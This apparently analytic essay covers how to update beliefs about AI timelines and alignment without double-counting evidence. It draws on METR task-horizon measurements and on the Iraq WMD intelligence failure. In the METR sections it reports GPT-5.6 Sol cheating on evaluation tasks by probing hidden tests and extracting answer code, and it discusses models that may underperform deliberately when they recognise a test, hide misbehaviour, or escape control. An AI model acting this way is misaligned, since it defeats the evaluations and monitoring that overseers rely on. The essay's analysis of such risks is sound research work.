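Suppose first that Mira concludes readable reasoning was never any help. She divides her odds on tractability by 2, and her credence falls from 50% to 33%. Her timeline stays where it was. Her probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI by 2035 still rises, because it depends on both beliefs. If she puts that risk at 2% when AI arrives by then and alignment is tractable, and at 20% when AI arrives by then and it isn't, the calculation is:

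with readable reasoning: 0.67 × (0.50 × 2% + 0.50 × 20%) = 7.3%

without it: 0.67 × (0.33 × 2% + 0.67 × 20%) = 9.3%

The report on Astra doesn't justify so large a change. Monitorability had decreased but not vanished, and Mira had known since 2025 that it might decrease. Suppose she had given readable reasoning a 50% chance of lasting until human-level AI, and put tractability at 67% if it lasts and 33% if it doesn't. If the report lowers that chance to 30%, her credence in tractability falls to 43% and her probability of catastrophe rises to 8.1%.

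The improved alignment evaluations are separate evidence in the other direction, and Mira should give them their own likelihood ratio. She should also check whether the evaluators relied partly on reading the model's reasoning, because if they did, lower monitorability makes a good result less reassuring.

Astra was also the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed, which might be a reason for Mira to shorten her timeline. But its capability would be equally good evidence if its reasoning were perfectly readable. If she shortens her timeline because the loss of readability alarms her, she is making a version of Tom's mistake with the chatbot.

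Other people's reactions to Astra mainly concerned whether models' reasoning would stay readable. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself, since other companies might go further until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. If that happened, Mira could raise the 30% again without changing her timeline.

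### One surprise or several?

Someone might object that Mira has counted one event as four. Developers discovered that reinforcement learning on checkable answers works for language models, and perhaps the rest was to be expected. R1-Zero's answers grew longer because longer reasoning earned more reward, so the gains from training and from thinking time have a common cause. A method that rewards results will also reward cheating whenever cheating produces them. DeepSeek expected this, and did not use neural networks to judge answers to reasoning problems because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges.

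For timelines, this objection is mostly right. Considered alone, the gains from thinking time might justify a likelihood ratio of 2. Mira uses 1.5 because she had already learned that the training worked. Using 2 for both would have raised her credence in an early arrival to 73%. The results from the three models also overlap as evidence. After o1, R1's AIME score added little evidence that the method worked, though it did show that another company could reproduce the result within about four months.

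The objection also partly holds for the bad news about alignment. If someone expected this kind of training to produce cheating, and so became less confident that alignment is tractable when they learned about the training, then METR's finding that the models cheat should lower their confidence only a little more.

The connection is much weaker for readable reasoning, which didn't follow from the success of the training. R1-Zero reached 77.9% although DeepSeek considered its text poorly readable, and DeepSeek needed further steps to make R1 clearer. By 2026, capability and monitorability were moving in opposite directions. Readable reasoning should therefore have its own likelihood ratio.

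Splitting the evidence from reasoning models into separate parts creates more opportunities for double-counting. But someone who assigned reasoning models a single likelihood ratio for alignment in 2025, without recording what went into it, would have to guess how much of that update to reverse after OpenAI's report on Astra.

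## Task-horizon measurements as a shared input to timelines and loss-of-control estimates

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. People use it both to predict when human-level AI will arrive and to judge how dangerous today's systems are. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying the same METR chart. They all rely on measurements from a few hundred tasks, so a measurement error can affect their timelines and risk estimates together.

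### How METR measures a horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages their successful times to get each task's length. Where it has no reliable time, it usually uses an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length.

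The curve has two adjustable numbers, the horizon h and a slope β. For a task of length t, the formula that METR (2026) gives in a March post on its modelling amounts to:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

A task exactly as long as h has odds of 1 to 1, so h is the 50% horizon. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimates a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These estimates imply a β of about 0.6. With that β, the model has a 60% chance of completing a six-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour one.

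A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish several times faster, so the model usually works alone for much less than 12 hours. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks near its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
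|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from January 2026, before METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting.

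Kwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the task horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, since 2019. After enlarging the task suite in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives about four months, which is between the last two figures.

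### From a horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, reports. One date it forecasts is the arrival of an automated coder, meaning an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Its model has many parts, but the central step is an extrapolation:

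months to wait = doubling time × log₂(horizon needed / horizon now)

If an automated coder needs a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must double 7.4 times from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. At four months per doubling, that would take 29.5 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the summer of 2028.

METR measured only the 12-hour horizon and the doubling time. A forecaster has to supply the other assumptions, starting with the horizon an automated coder needs. If that horizon is ten working years instead of one, the coder arrives 13 months later. Allowing for a tenfold gap between METR's tidy tasks and real programming adds another 13 months. The AI Futures Project also allows for later doublings being easier than earlier ones and for AI speeding up its own development. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the wait for a horizon of one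 working year would fall from 29.5 months to 22.

Even then, an automated coder isn't human-level AI. It might be poor at choosing which experiments to run or at work unrelated to computing, so a timeline for human-level AI needs further assumptions about how long those abilities would take to follow.

### From a horizon to a safety argument

METR uses the same measurement to argue that some models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged that the model posed a low risk of causing disaster through automating AI research or through rogue replication, in which an AI copies itself to computers outside its developer's control and keeps itself running. Either would take long and difficult work, so a model with a short horizon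 should fail at it whatever its goals are.

In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that current models' limited capabilities do more than their alignment to reduce the risk of catastrophic loss of control. It also judged that Sol fell short of the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

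A short horizon isn't enough to support an argument from inability. The tasks must also test the abilities that matter, which might include deceiving people as well as writing code, and the testers must see the model's best work. Better tools or a larger budget could reveal more ability, and a model that recognised the test might deliberately do badly. That last possibility isn't far-fetched, since METR noticed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment.

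How people use the model also matters. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended on no dangerous changes in what the model could access, how it was built or what its training rewarded. A horizon also describes only one agent on one task. By METR's definition, a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, so a model with a modest horizon might still do serious damage if its developer ran a thousand copies.

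Finally, the margin of safety has to last until the next test. Suppose an AI could automate AI research once its horizon reached 100 hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon is 3.1 doublings short of that, so if horizons double every four months, the argument would apply to its successors for about a year. If the doubling time fell to two months, it would apply for only about six months.

A speed-up of that size may have begun. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found in an autumn 2026 investigation that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety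 policy. Others attribute much of the increase to higher spending. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind them.

### When the shared number is wrong

A person can use the same task-horizon measurement to estimate both timelines and loss-of-control risk without counting it twice. What an AI can do affects both how soon it could replace programmers and how much harm it could cause now, so someone who learns that the horizon is shorter than they thought may lengthen their timeline and worry less about current models.

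An error in METR's task-horizon estimate affects both conclusions. If the estimate is too high, the projected date is too early and the safety margin looks too thin. If it is too low, both conclusions are too reassuring. In either case, the forecaster and the safety evaluator may seem to confirm each other when both have relied on the same mistake.

METR found a mistake of this kind in March 2026. Its fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and exaggerated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction cut recent values by up to 20%. Suppose it reduced a model's horizon from 15 hours to 12. At a four-month doubling time, the change in the projected date is:

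4 × log₂(15 / 12) = 4 × 0.32 = 1.3 months later

The safety argument with the 100-hour limit also holds for 1.3 months longer, because the calculation has the same form. Anyone who moved both beliefs because of the old figure should move both back a little.

The delay grows if the correction also changes the trend. The correction reduced earlier models' 50% horizons by less than later models', which flattened the trend line. Suppose a forecaster had measured six doublings over two years and now finds only 5.7. The doubling time rises from 4 months to 4.2, and the wait for a horizon of one working year rises from 28.2 months to 31.2. The delay is therefore three months, compared with 1.3 if the trend had stayed the same.

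The same correction generally raised the 80% horizons. So in March, a forecaster who extrapolates the 80% figure should have moved their date earlier, while one who extrapolates the 50% figure should have moved it later.

Other uncertainties are larger:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the horizon | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| March correction, at its largest | 20% lower | 1.3 months later |
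| Different tasks (GPT-5, January 2026) | 55% higher | 2.5 months earlier |
| Leaving out public tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 3 months later |
| Bottom to top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 | 12-fold | 15 months |

The main difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, none takes over 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for five of the 31. The longest tasks are also likely to be shorter than METR believes, because overestimating a task's length can put it among the longest. METR's rough attempt to remove this noise lowered the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy".

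A noisy estimate can still be informative. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. When the 12-hour estimate came out the next month, she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts had been much too conservative, but warned readers not to take the specific number literally. Her conclusion was reasonable because such a high result so early was more likely if progress was fast, though it could also have happened by chance.

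The change of tasks in January shows how one measurement error can affect two conclusions. When Greenblatt of Redwood Research lengthened his timeline in August 2025, one of his reasons was that horizons hadn't jumped to something like eight hours. METR had estimated GPT-5's horizon at 138 minutes. It had also concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks from automated research or rogue replication. The new tasks raised the GPT-5 estimate to 214 minutes, so the original figure had made both conclusions look better supported than they were. Both may well survive, because 214 minutes is still far below eight hours. But anyone who had treated them as independent reassurances would have counted the same low estimate twice.

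Even a correctly measured time horizon can mislead people about the pace of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models' horizons rose through much of this easier range in 2024, so the fast trend since 2024 may partly reflect its starting point.

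A second measurement helps only if its errors are different from the first's. Some forecasters estimate the horizons of untested models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by assuming that five points correspond to one doubling. They derived this rule from METR's horizons, so any error in those horizons carries over to the new estimates. METR's newer "expenditure horizon" is more independent. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, it compares what humans and AI must spend to achieve the same improvement. On a public contest to train a small language model faster, AI was cheaper only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model, but the human costs are uncertain because nobody knows exactly how much labour went into past improvements.

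### GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mostly on how it scored cheating. In some tasks Sol submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It obtained three horizons:

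| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The numbers differ so much because they depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. At a four-month doubling time, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals more than 18 months of progress, compared with 1.3 months for METR's correction. The lower estimate also puts the model below the hypothetical 100-hour limit, while the higher one puts it above.

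METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It based its judgement about Sol's capabilities on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This use of the trend connects the forecast to the safety argument. If METR judged Sol to be near the trend because it expected Sol to be there, a forecaster shouldn't cite that judgement as new evidence that the trend is continuing.

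Sol's performance in the test runs is evidence about capability, and how often it cheated is evidence about alignment. Using both isn't double-counting, as long as the likelihood ratio for the cheating allows for more capable models finding more loopholes. Suppose Mira thinks a very capable model has an 80% chance of cheating frequently if alignment is intractable and a 60% chance if it is tractable, a ratio of 1.3. For a weaker model, her figures are 40% and 20%, a ratio of 2. If the ingenuity of Sol's exploits has already convinced her that it is very capable, she should start from 1.3. She should then lower it further to account for what she learned from METR's earlier reports of cheating.

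Scoring Sol's cheating as success gives a 270-hour horizon. Treating that horizon and the cheating as two separate warnings would be double-counting, because the estimate depends on the cheating. The exploits may have taken skill, which would be some evidence of capability, but extracting the answer to a long task doesn't show that the model could have done the task.

Optimists can make the opposite mistake with the 11.3-hour figure. A failed run is usually evidence that a model lacks ability, but some of Sol's runs were scored as failures because it broke the rules, and it might have succeeded if it had followed them. METR's usual scoring can therefore make a model look weaker, and so safer, when it breaks the rules more often. Anyone who uses the 11.3-hour figure in a safety argument has to ask how many of the failures were due to inability.

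METR took the detection and reporting of Sol's overt cheating as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. It also said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. These positions are consistent as views about whether OpenAI's monitoring works, because visible misconduct is evidence that it does and a sudden absence of misconduct might count against it. But someone who becomes more worried about catastrophe when a model cheats, and also plans to become more worried if the next one doesn't, is breaking the rule that current credence should equal expected future credence.

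METR also warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The evidence about alignment may therefore be as sensitive to the test's design as the evidence about capability.

### Realism and reliability

Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to provide much evidence about whether AI will replace workers or endanger anyone. Software scores all of them, none involves working or competing with other agents, and few have severe penalties for mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar tasks, perhaps by accident.

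METR accepts much of this. It likens its human completion times to those of a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of the original paper says that good tasks are expensive to make, so the team made about as few as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. METR's main defence is that horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, though from different levels. If horizons on real work are shorter by a constant factor, the trend still gives the right growth rate, and the forecast dates only need to move later by a fixed amount.

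In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses Google's and OpenAI's data on their own research to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations of METR's chart give a figure 33 times as high as OpenAI's. If that gap were constant, it would delay a forecast by 20 months, but Naam argues that it is widening.

OpenAI's figures support his view at one success rate and METR's at another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to those four percentages gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to about 2 hours 15 minutes, a doubling time of roughly five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes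 to 16. The fit is rough, especially for the 80% horizon, which is far shorter than any of the tasks. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved. Still, the fit suggests that the agents got much better at sometimes completing long tasks but hardly any better at reliably completing short ones.

The success rate used to measure a task horizon matters more for timelines than for loss-of-control estimates. A company can't replace its programmers with a system that fails half the time, so an automated coder needs a long horizon at a high success rate. METR expects horizons at a 99% success rate to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%, but measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

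An AI trying to escape its developer's control might need to succeed only once in many attempts. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gives it a one-in-ten chance of success on tasks of about 470 hours. That is far longer than any task METR has used, so nobody knows whether the curve is accurate at that length. Poor reliability is therefore a good reason to expect later automation but only weak evidence of safety. Poor performance on messy work is stronger evidence of safety, because an escape would involve unfamiliar conditions and people trying to stop it.

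METR has begun to test that kind of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. This is evidence that AI can't yet automate all of AI research, which supports the safety argument and lengthens timelines for the same reason. However, METR had reported weeks earlier that AI was probably already speeding up research at Anthropic a great deal, so a model doesn't need good research judgement to make the next one arrive sooner.

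## Methods from intelligence analysis for correlated evidence

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly told policymakers that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The agencies had many reports, but important judgements about different weapons depended on the same few sources. AI timelines and safety arguments can likewise depend on the same METR chart.

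Two official inquiries examined what had gone wrong. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004, and the WMD Commission, a presidential commission, published its findings, including a *Case Study* of Iraq, in 2005. Between them, they describe several forms of double-counting in a case where investigators could later check the assessments by looking for the weapons.

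### Layers of judgement and a single source

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence calls it "layering" when analysts build an assessment mainly on earlier judgements, with little new reporting. It accepts that analysts often have to do this. The mistake is to leave out the uncertainty of the earlier judgements.

In its main example, analysts thought the presence of a particular tanker truck might indicate activity involving chemical or biological weapons. They inferred from this that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They then inferred from this possible movement that Iraq had resumed production and had stockpiled as much as 500 tonnes, much of it in the past year.

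Suppose each of these three steps has a 70% chance of being right if the steps before it are right. The chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. An analyst who treats each judgement as a fact when making the next one will report 70% for the final conclusion.

Increased satellite coverage was another problem with the images of Iraqi depots. The WMD Commission found that satellites photographed suspected weapons sites more than twice as often in 2002 as in 2001, and that analysts didn't know how much coverage had grown. Some of the apparent increase in activity may therefore have come from taking more photographs. After the war, the agency responsible for the images concluded that the trucks had probably been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

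The biological estimate depended on an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. The service refused to let Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him. Three other people supplied one report each. Intelligence officers had already judged one of the three a fabricator, and another took back his story in 2003. Yet the 2002 estimate attributed its claims about the laboratories to multiple sources, and it changed the earlier judgement that Iraq "could have" biological weapons to a judgement that Iraq "has" them.

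Even people inside the CIA didn't realise how much depended on Curveball. A senior officer who heard in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator passed the warning on, but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed other sources supported the claim. After the invasion, troops found two suspicious trailers. Curveball picked out parts in photographs of them that were like those he had described, so the apparent corroboration came from Curveball himself. Investigators later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen.

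Analysts of Iraq's chemical weapons had been coming to think there wasn't much of a programme, until Curveball's reports about biological weapons changed their minds. They reasoned that a government hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. This is a reasonable inference from a common cause, like Helen's from scaling. But it made the chemical estimate depend on Curveball too, so the analysts should have accounted for his unreliability.

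Finally, the analysts let almost any observation count in favour of their theory. When inspectors found no weapons, the analysts credited Iraq with skill at hiding them. But finding none should have made the analysts less confident if finding some would have made them more so. They also asked whether some aluminium tubes Iraq was buying could be used to enrich uranium, and decided that they could. They gave too little weight to the tubes' dimensions, which exactly matched those of tubes in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996.

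The commission thought the agencies could have been less wrong, and much more open about how little they knew. It didn't think better reasoning would necessarily have led to the right answer, because Iraq had hidden weapons before and Saddam Hussein behaved as if he still had some.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies already had a method that was supposed to prevent some of these mistakes. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described it in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which collects articles he wrote between 1978 and 1986. He wanted analysts to compare several explanations at once instead of looking for support for their favourite. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out the steps:

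1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from people who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each one.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis.
4. Delete the rows that fit every hypothesis equally well, since they have no diagnosticity.
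5. Rank the hypotheses by how little evidence counts against them.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few items that might be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers.
8. Name future observations that would change the ranking.

In the fourth step, an analyst should delete "Iraq is buying strong aluminium tubes" because it fits both uranium enrichment and rockets. "The tubes match Iraq's declared rockets exactly" should stay because it fits rockets much better than enrichment.

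Researchers have found little evidence that the method improves judgement. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, ran an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts. They gave a randomly chosen half a half-day of training in the method and told them to use it. The rest could work as they liked.

The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. By Bayes' theorem, the man had a 46% chance of being Conda, a 31% chance of being Dengo, and smaller chances of belonging to the other two tribes.

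| | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The training changed how the analysts worked, but they were no more likely to get the right answer. One likely reason is that Heuer's steps don't include prior probabilities. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its population share shows that the 12 characteristics supported the Acanda and the Conda about equally, but the Acanda were only 5% of the population. Someone who ignored the population shares could easily have chosen the wrong tribe even after weighing the characteristics perfectly.

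A defender of the method could reply that few of the analysts used it as taught. Only five of the 25 ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, as they had learned. Most also counted the evidence in favour, and so kept information that Heuer's rule discards. The experiment therefore tested the method as analysts practise it after a short course.

Other studies also give the method little support. Earlier experiments were small, and in one, with 24 people, the method reduced confirmation bias only among those with no experience of analysis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, found that among the same 50 analysts, those using the method gave probabilities that were less coherent and slightly less accurate. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities to obey the rules of probability, then averaging several people's answers, helped much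 more. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave people evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and again found no advantage for the method.

None of these experiments was mainly about correlated evidence. Dhami and her colleagues calculated the right answer by assuming that the 12 characteristics were independent within each tribe. The items of evidence about Iraq were far from independent, and a table can hide that. Someone filling in Heuer's table could have given Curveball's claims a hundred rows, all inconsistent with the hypothesis that Iraq had no laboratories. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) warn in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that working through the evidence one item at a time discourages analysts from considering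 how the items depend on one another.

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH part 1)*, a summary of the method from the SANS Internet Storm Center, recommends marking each item's credibility as high, medium or low, but these ratings don't show whether items depend on the same source. A hundred reports of medium credibility that all rely on one man will look like strong evidence unless the table also records that they will all be false if he is lying.

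*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, argues more broadly that Heuer and his later co-author Randolph Pherson blame failures on emotion and psychological bias while neglecting errors of logic. Double-counting supports this criticism, since a calm and open-minded analyst can still count a single source, such as Curveball, a hundred times.

### Putting the source into the calculation

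David Schum, who studied evidence in law and intelligence, recommended separating an event from a report of it. A source may lie, may honestly believe something false, or may have been badly placed to see what happened. An analyst has to allow for each of these possibilities before deciding how much weight to give the report.

Suppose an analyst gives mobile laboratories a 50% chance of existing. A source says they exist. The analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that he is reliable, in which case he will report laboratories only if they are real. There is a 30% chance that he is a fabricator who would report them anyway. Then:

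probability of the report if the laboratories exist: 0.7 + 0.3 = 1

probability of the report if they don't: 0.3

The likelihood ratio is 1/0.3, or 3.3, and the analyst's credence should rise to 77%. If the same man sends 99 more reports, and a fabricator would have sent them too, the credence should stay at 77%. An analyst who treated just the first three reports as independent would reach 97%.

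Further reports can add evidence if they help show whether the source is reliable. If a fabricator had only a 50% chance of staying consistent across a hundred reports, and this source did so, the ratio rises to 5.7 and the credence to 85%. If the analyst then learns that the source made everything up, the ratio falls to 1 and the credence returns to 50%.

Schum also distinguished two kinds of overlap. Two people may report the same event, as Helen's colleagues did when they all judged the same new model. Or they may report different events, one of which makes the other unsurprising, as with the model's results in mathematics and coding.

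A Bayesian network can represent both kinds. It is a diagram like Helen's, with a probability table for each claim. The analyst draws arrows from "Curveball is reliable" to each of his reports, and from "Iraq is hiding weapons" to the biological and chemical programmes. When the analyst begins to doubt Curveball, a computer can use the arrows and tables to calculate how much to lower the estimates for both programmes.

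The probabilities in a Bayesian network are hard to supply. A claim that depends on four others, each true or false, needs 16 conditional probabilities, and analysts would have to guess most of them. Dhami and her colleagues suggest Bayesian reasoning as an alternative to Heuer's method but expect people to need software for it. Analysts also can't include a connection that nobody has noticed. The CIA officer who thought the warning about Curveball was no big deal would probably have drawn arrows from several other sources, none of which existed.

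### A matrix for timelines and alignment

Suppose Leila wants to compare four hypotheses about AI. Human-level AI arrives by 2035 (short) or later (long), and alignment is either tractable or hard. She begins with 25% for each combination. She considers three pieces of evidence and marks each as consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis:

| Evidence | Short, tractable | Short, hard | Long, tractable | Long, hard | Source |
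|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's fluency | C | C | I | I | Language models |
| Models' grasp of human values | C | I | C | I | Language models |
| Task horizons doubling every few months | C | C | I | I | Language models, METR's tests |
| Number of inconsistent items | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | |

Leila could change the ranking by splitting the evidence differently. If she entered the values evidence a second time, for another chatbot, the two middle hypotheses would tie. The letters also depend on disputed views. Someone closer to MIRI's position would mark the values row C for every hypothesis and then delete it, following Heuer's fourth step.

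The last column contains a warning, because all three rows describe the success of one kind of system. To allow for that, Leila replaces the letters with likelihood ratios. For a short timeline she writes down two figures, one for each item on its own and one that assumes she already knows the rows above:

| Evidence | Short timeline, item alone | Short timeline, given rows above | Tractable alignment |
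|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's fluency | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Models' grasp of human values | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Task-horizon trend | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| All three | 12 | 3 | 1.5 |

On its own, a model's grasp of human values would be a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, because a weak model couldn't understand them. Once Leila knows how fluent these models are, she learns nothing more about timing from their grasp of values. The task-horizon trend is partly new evidence, since a fluent chatbot might never have learned to complete long tasks.

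Multiplying the second column gives odds of 12 to 1 for a short timeline, or 92%. Multiplying the third gives 3 to 1, or 75%, which is correct given her figures. Her credence that alignment is tractable rises to 60% either way, because only one row affects it. Using the third column, the four hypotheses end at 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, in the order of the first table.

The shared source also matters when she tests how sensitive her conclusion is. If she decides that METR's trend is worthless, she divides her odds by 1.5, and her credence in a short timeline falls only to 67%. But if she concludes that language models can't lead to human-level AI, all three rows stop supporting a short timeline, and she should go back to 50% or lower. She would miss this if she only removed one row at a time. In 2002, an analyst could have deleted any one of Curveball's reports without affecting the estimate,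 even though most of the estimate's support came from Curveball.

### Maps and trees for AI risk

Researchers have built larger tools of this kind for AI. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project extended Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 diagram of the main disagreements about alignment. The project's 2022 summary report, by Sam Clarke, Cottier and colleagues, describes a much bigger map that covers how human-level AI might arise, how quickly it might then improve, whether trained systems develop goals of their own, which safety research could help, and how people might lose control.

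MTAIR deals with dependence by linking claims across these subjects. Someone who changes their mind about how AI will be built can follow the links to see which of their other beliefs should change. The team also built a software version that accepts probabilities, but anyone who wants numbers from it must supply many of their own. The project drew on an extensive literature review and discussions with experts, and it mainly produced this structure of linked claims, not a new estimate of the risk. It is therefore better at showing that two beliefs share a premise than at measuring how much the premise matters.

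The Forecasting Research Institute took a narrower approach, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues described in a 2024 report on "conditional trees". These are simplified Bayesian networks made of questions about future events. The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their minds on AI risk, and turned their responses into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, depending on the answers to these questions.

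On average, the questions due to be settled by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The result is promising, but it comes from a very small group, and nobody can check yet whether the forecasters were right to expect the answers to change their minds.

A conditional tree makes forecasters commit in advance to how a particular event would change their estimate. It accounts for overlap between events only if someone includes a question about that overlap. Two questions about the same experiment might each score well even though the second would add almost nothing once a forecaster knew the answer to the first. Adding a branch for every combination of answers soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations. The method also needs long conversations with experts, so few individuals could use it for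 their own beliefs.

### A procedure for one person

Someone who wants to avoid double-counting can get much of the benefit with a notebook:

1. **Log each observation once.** Record what happened, where the information came from, and which beliefs it affects. Further articles about the same event go under the same entry, with a note of anything new they contain.
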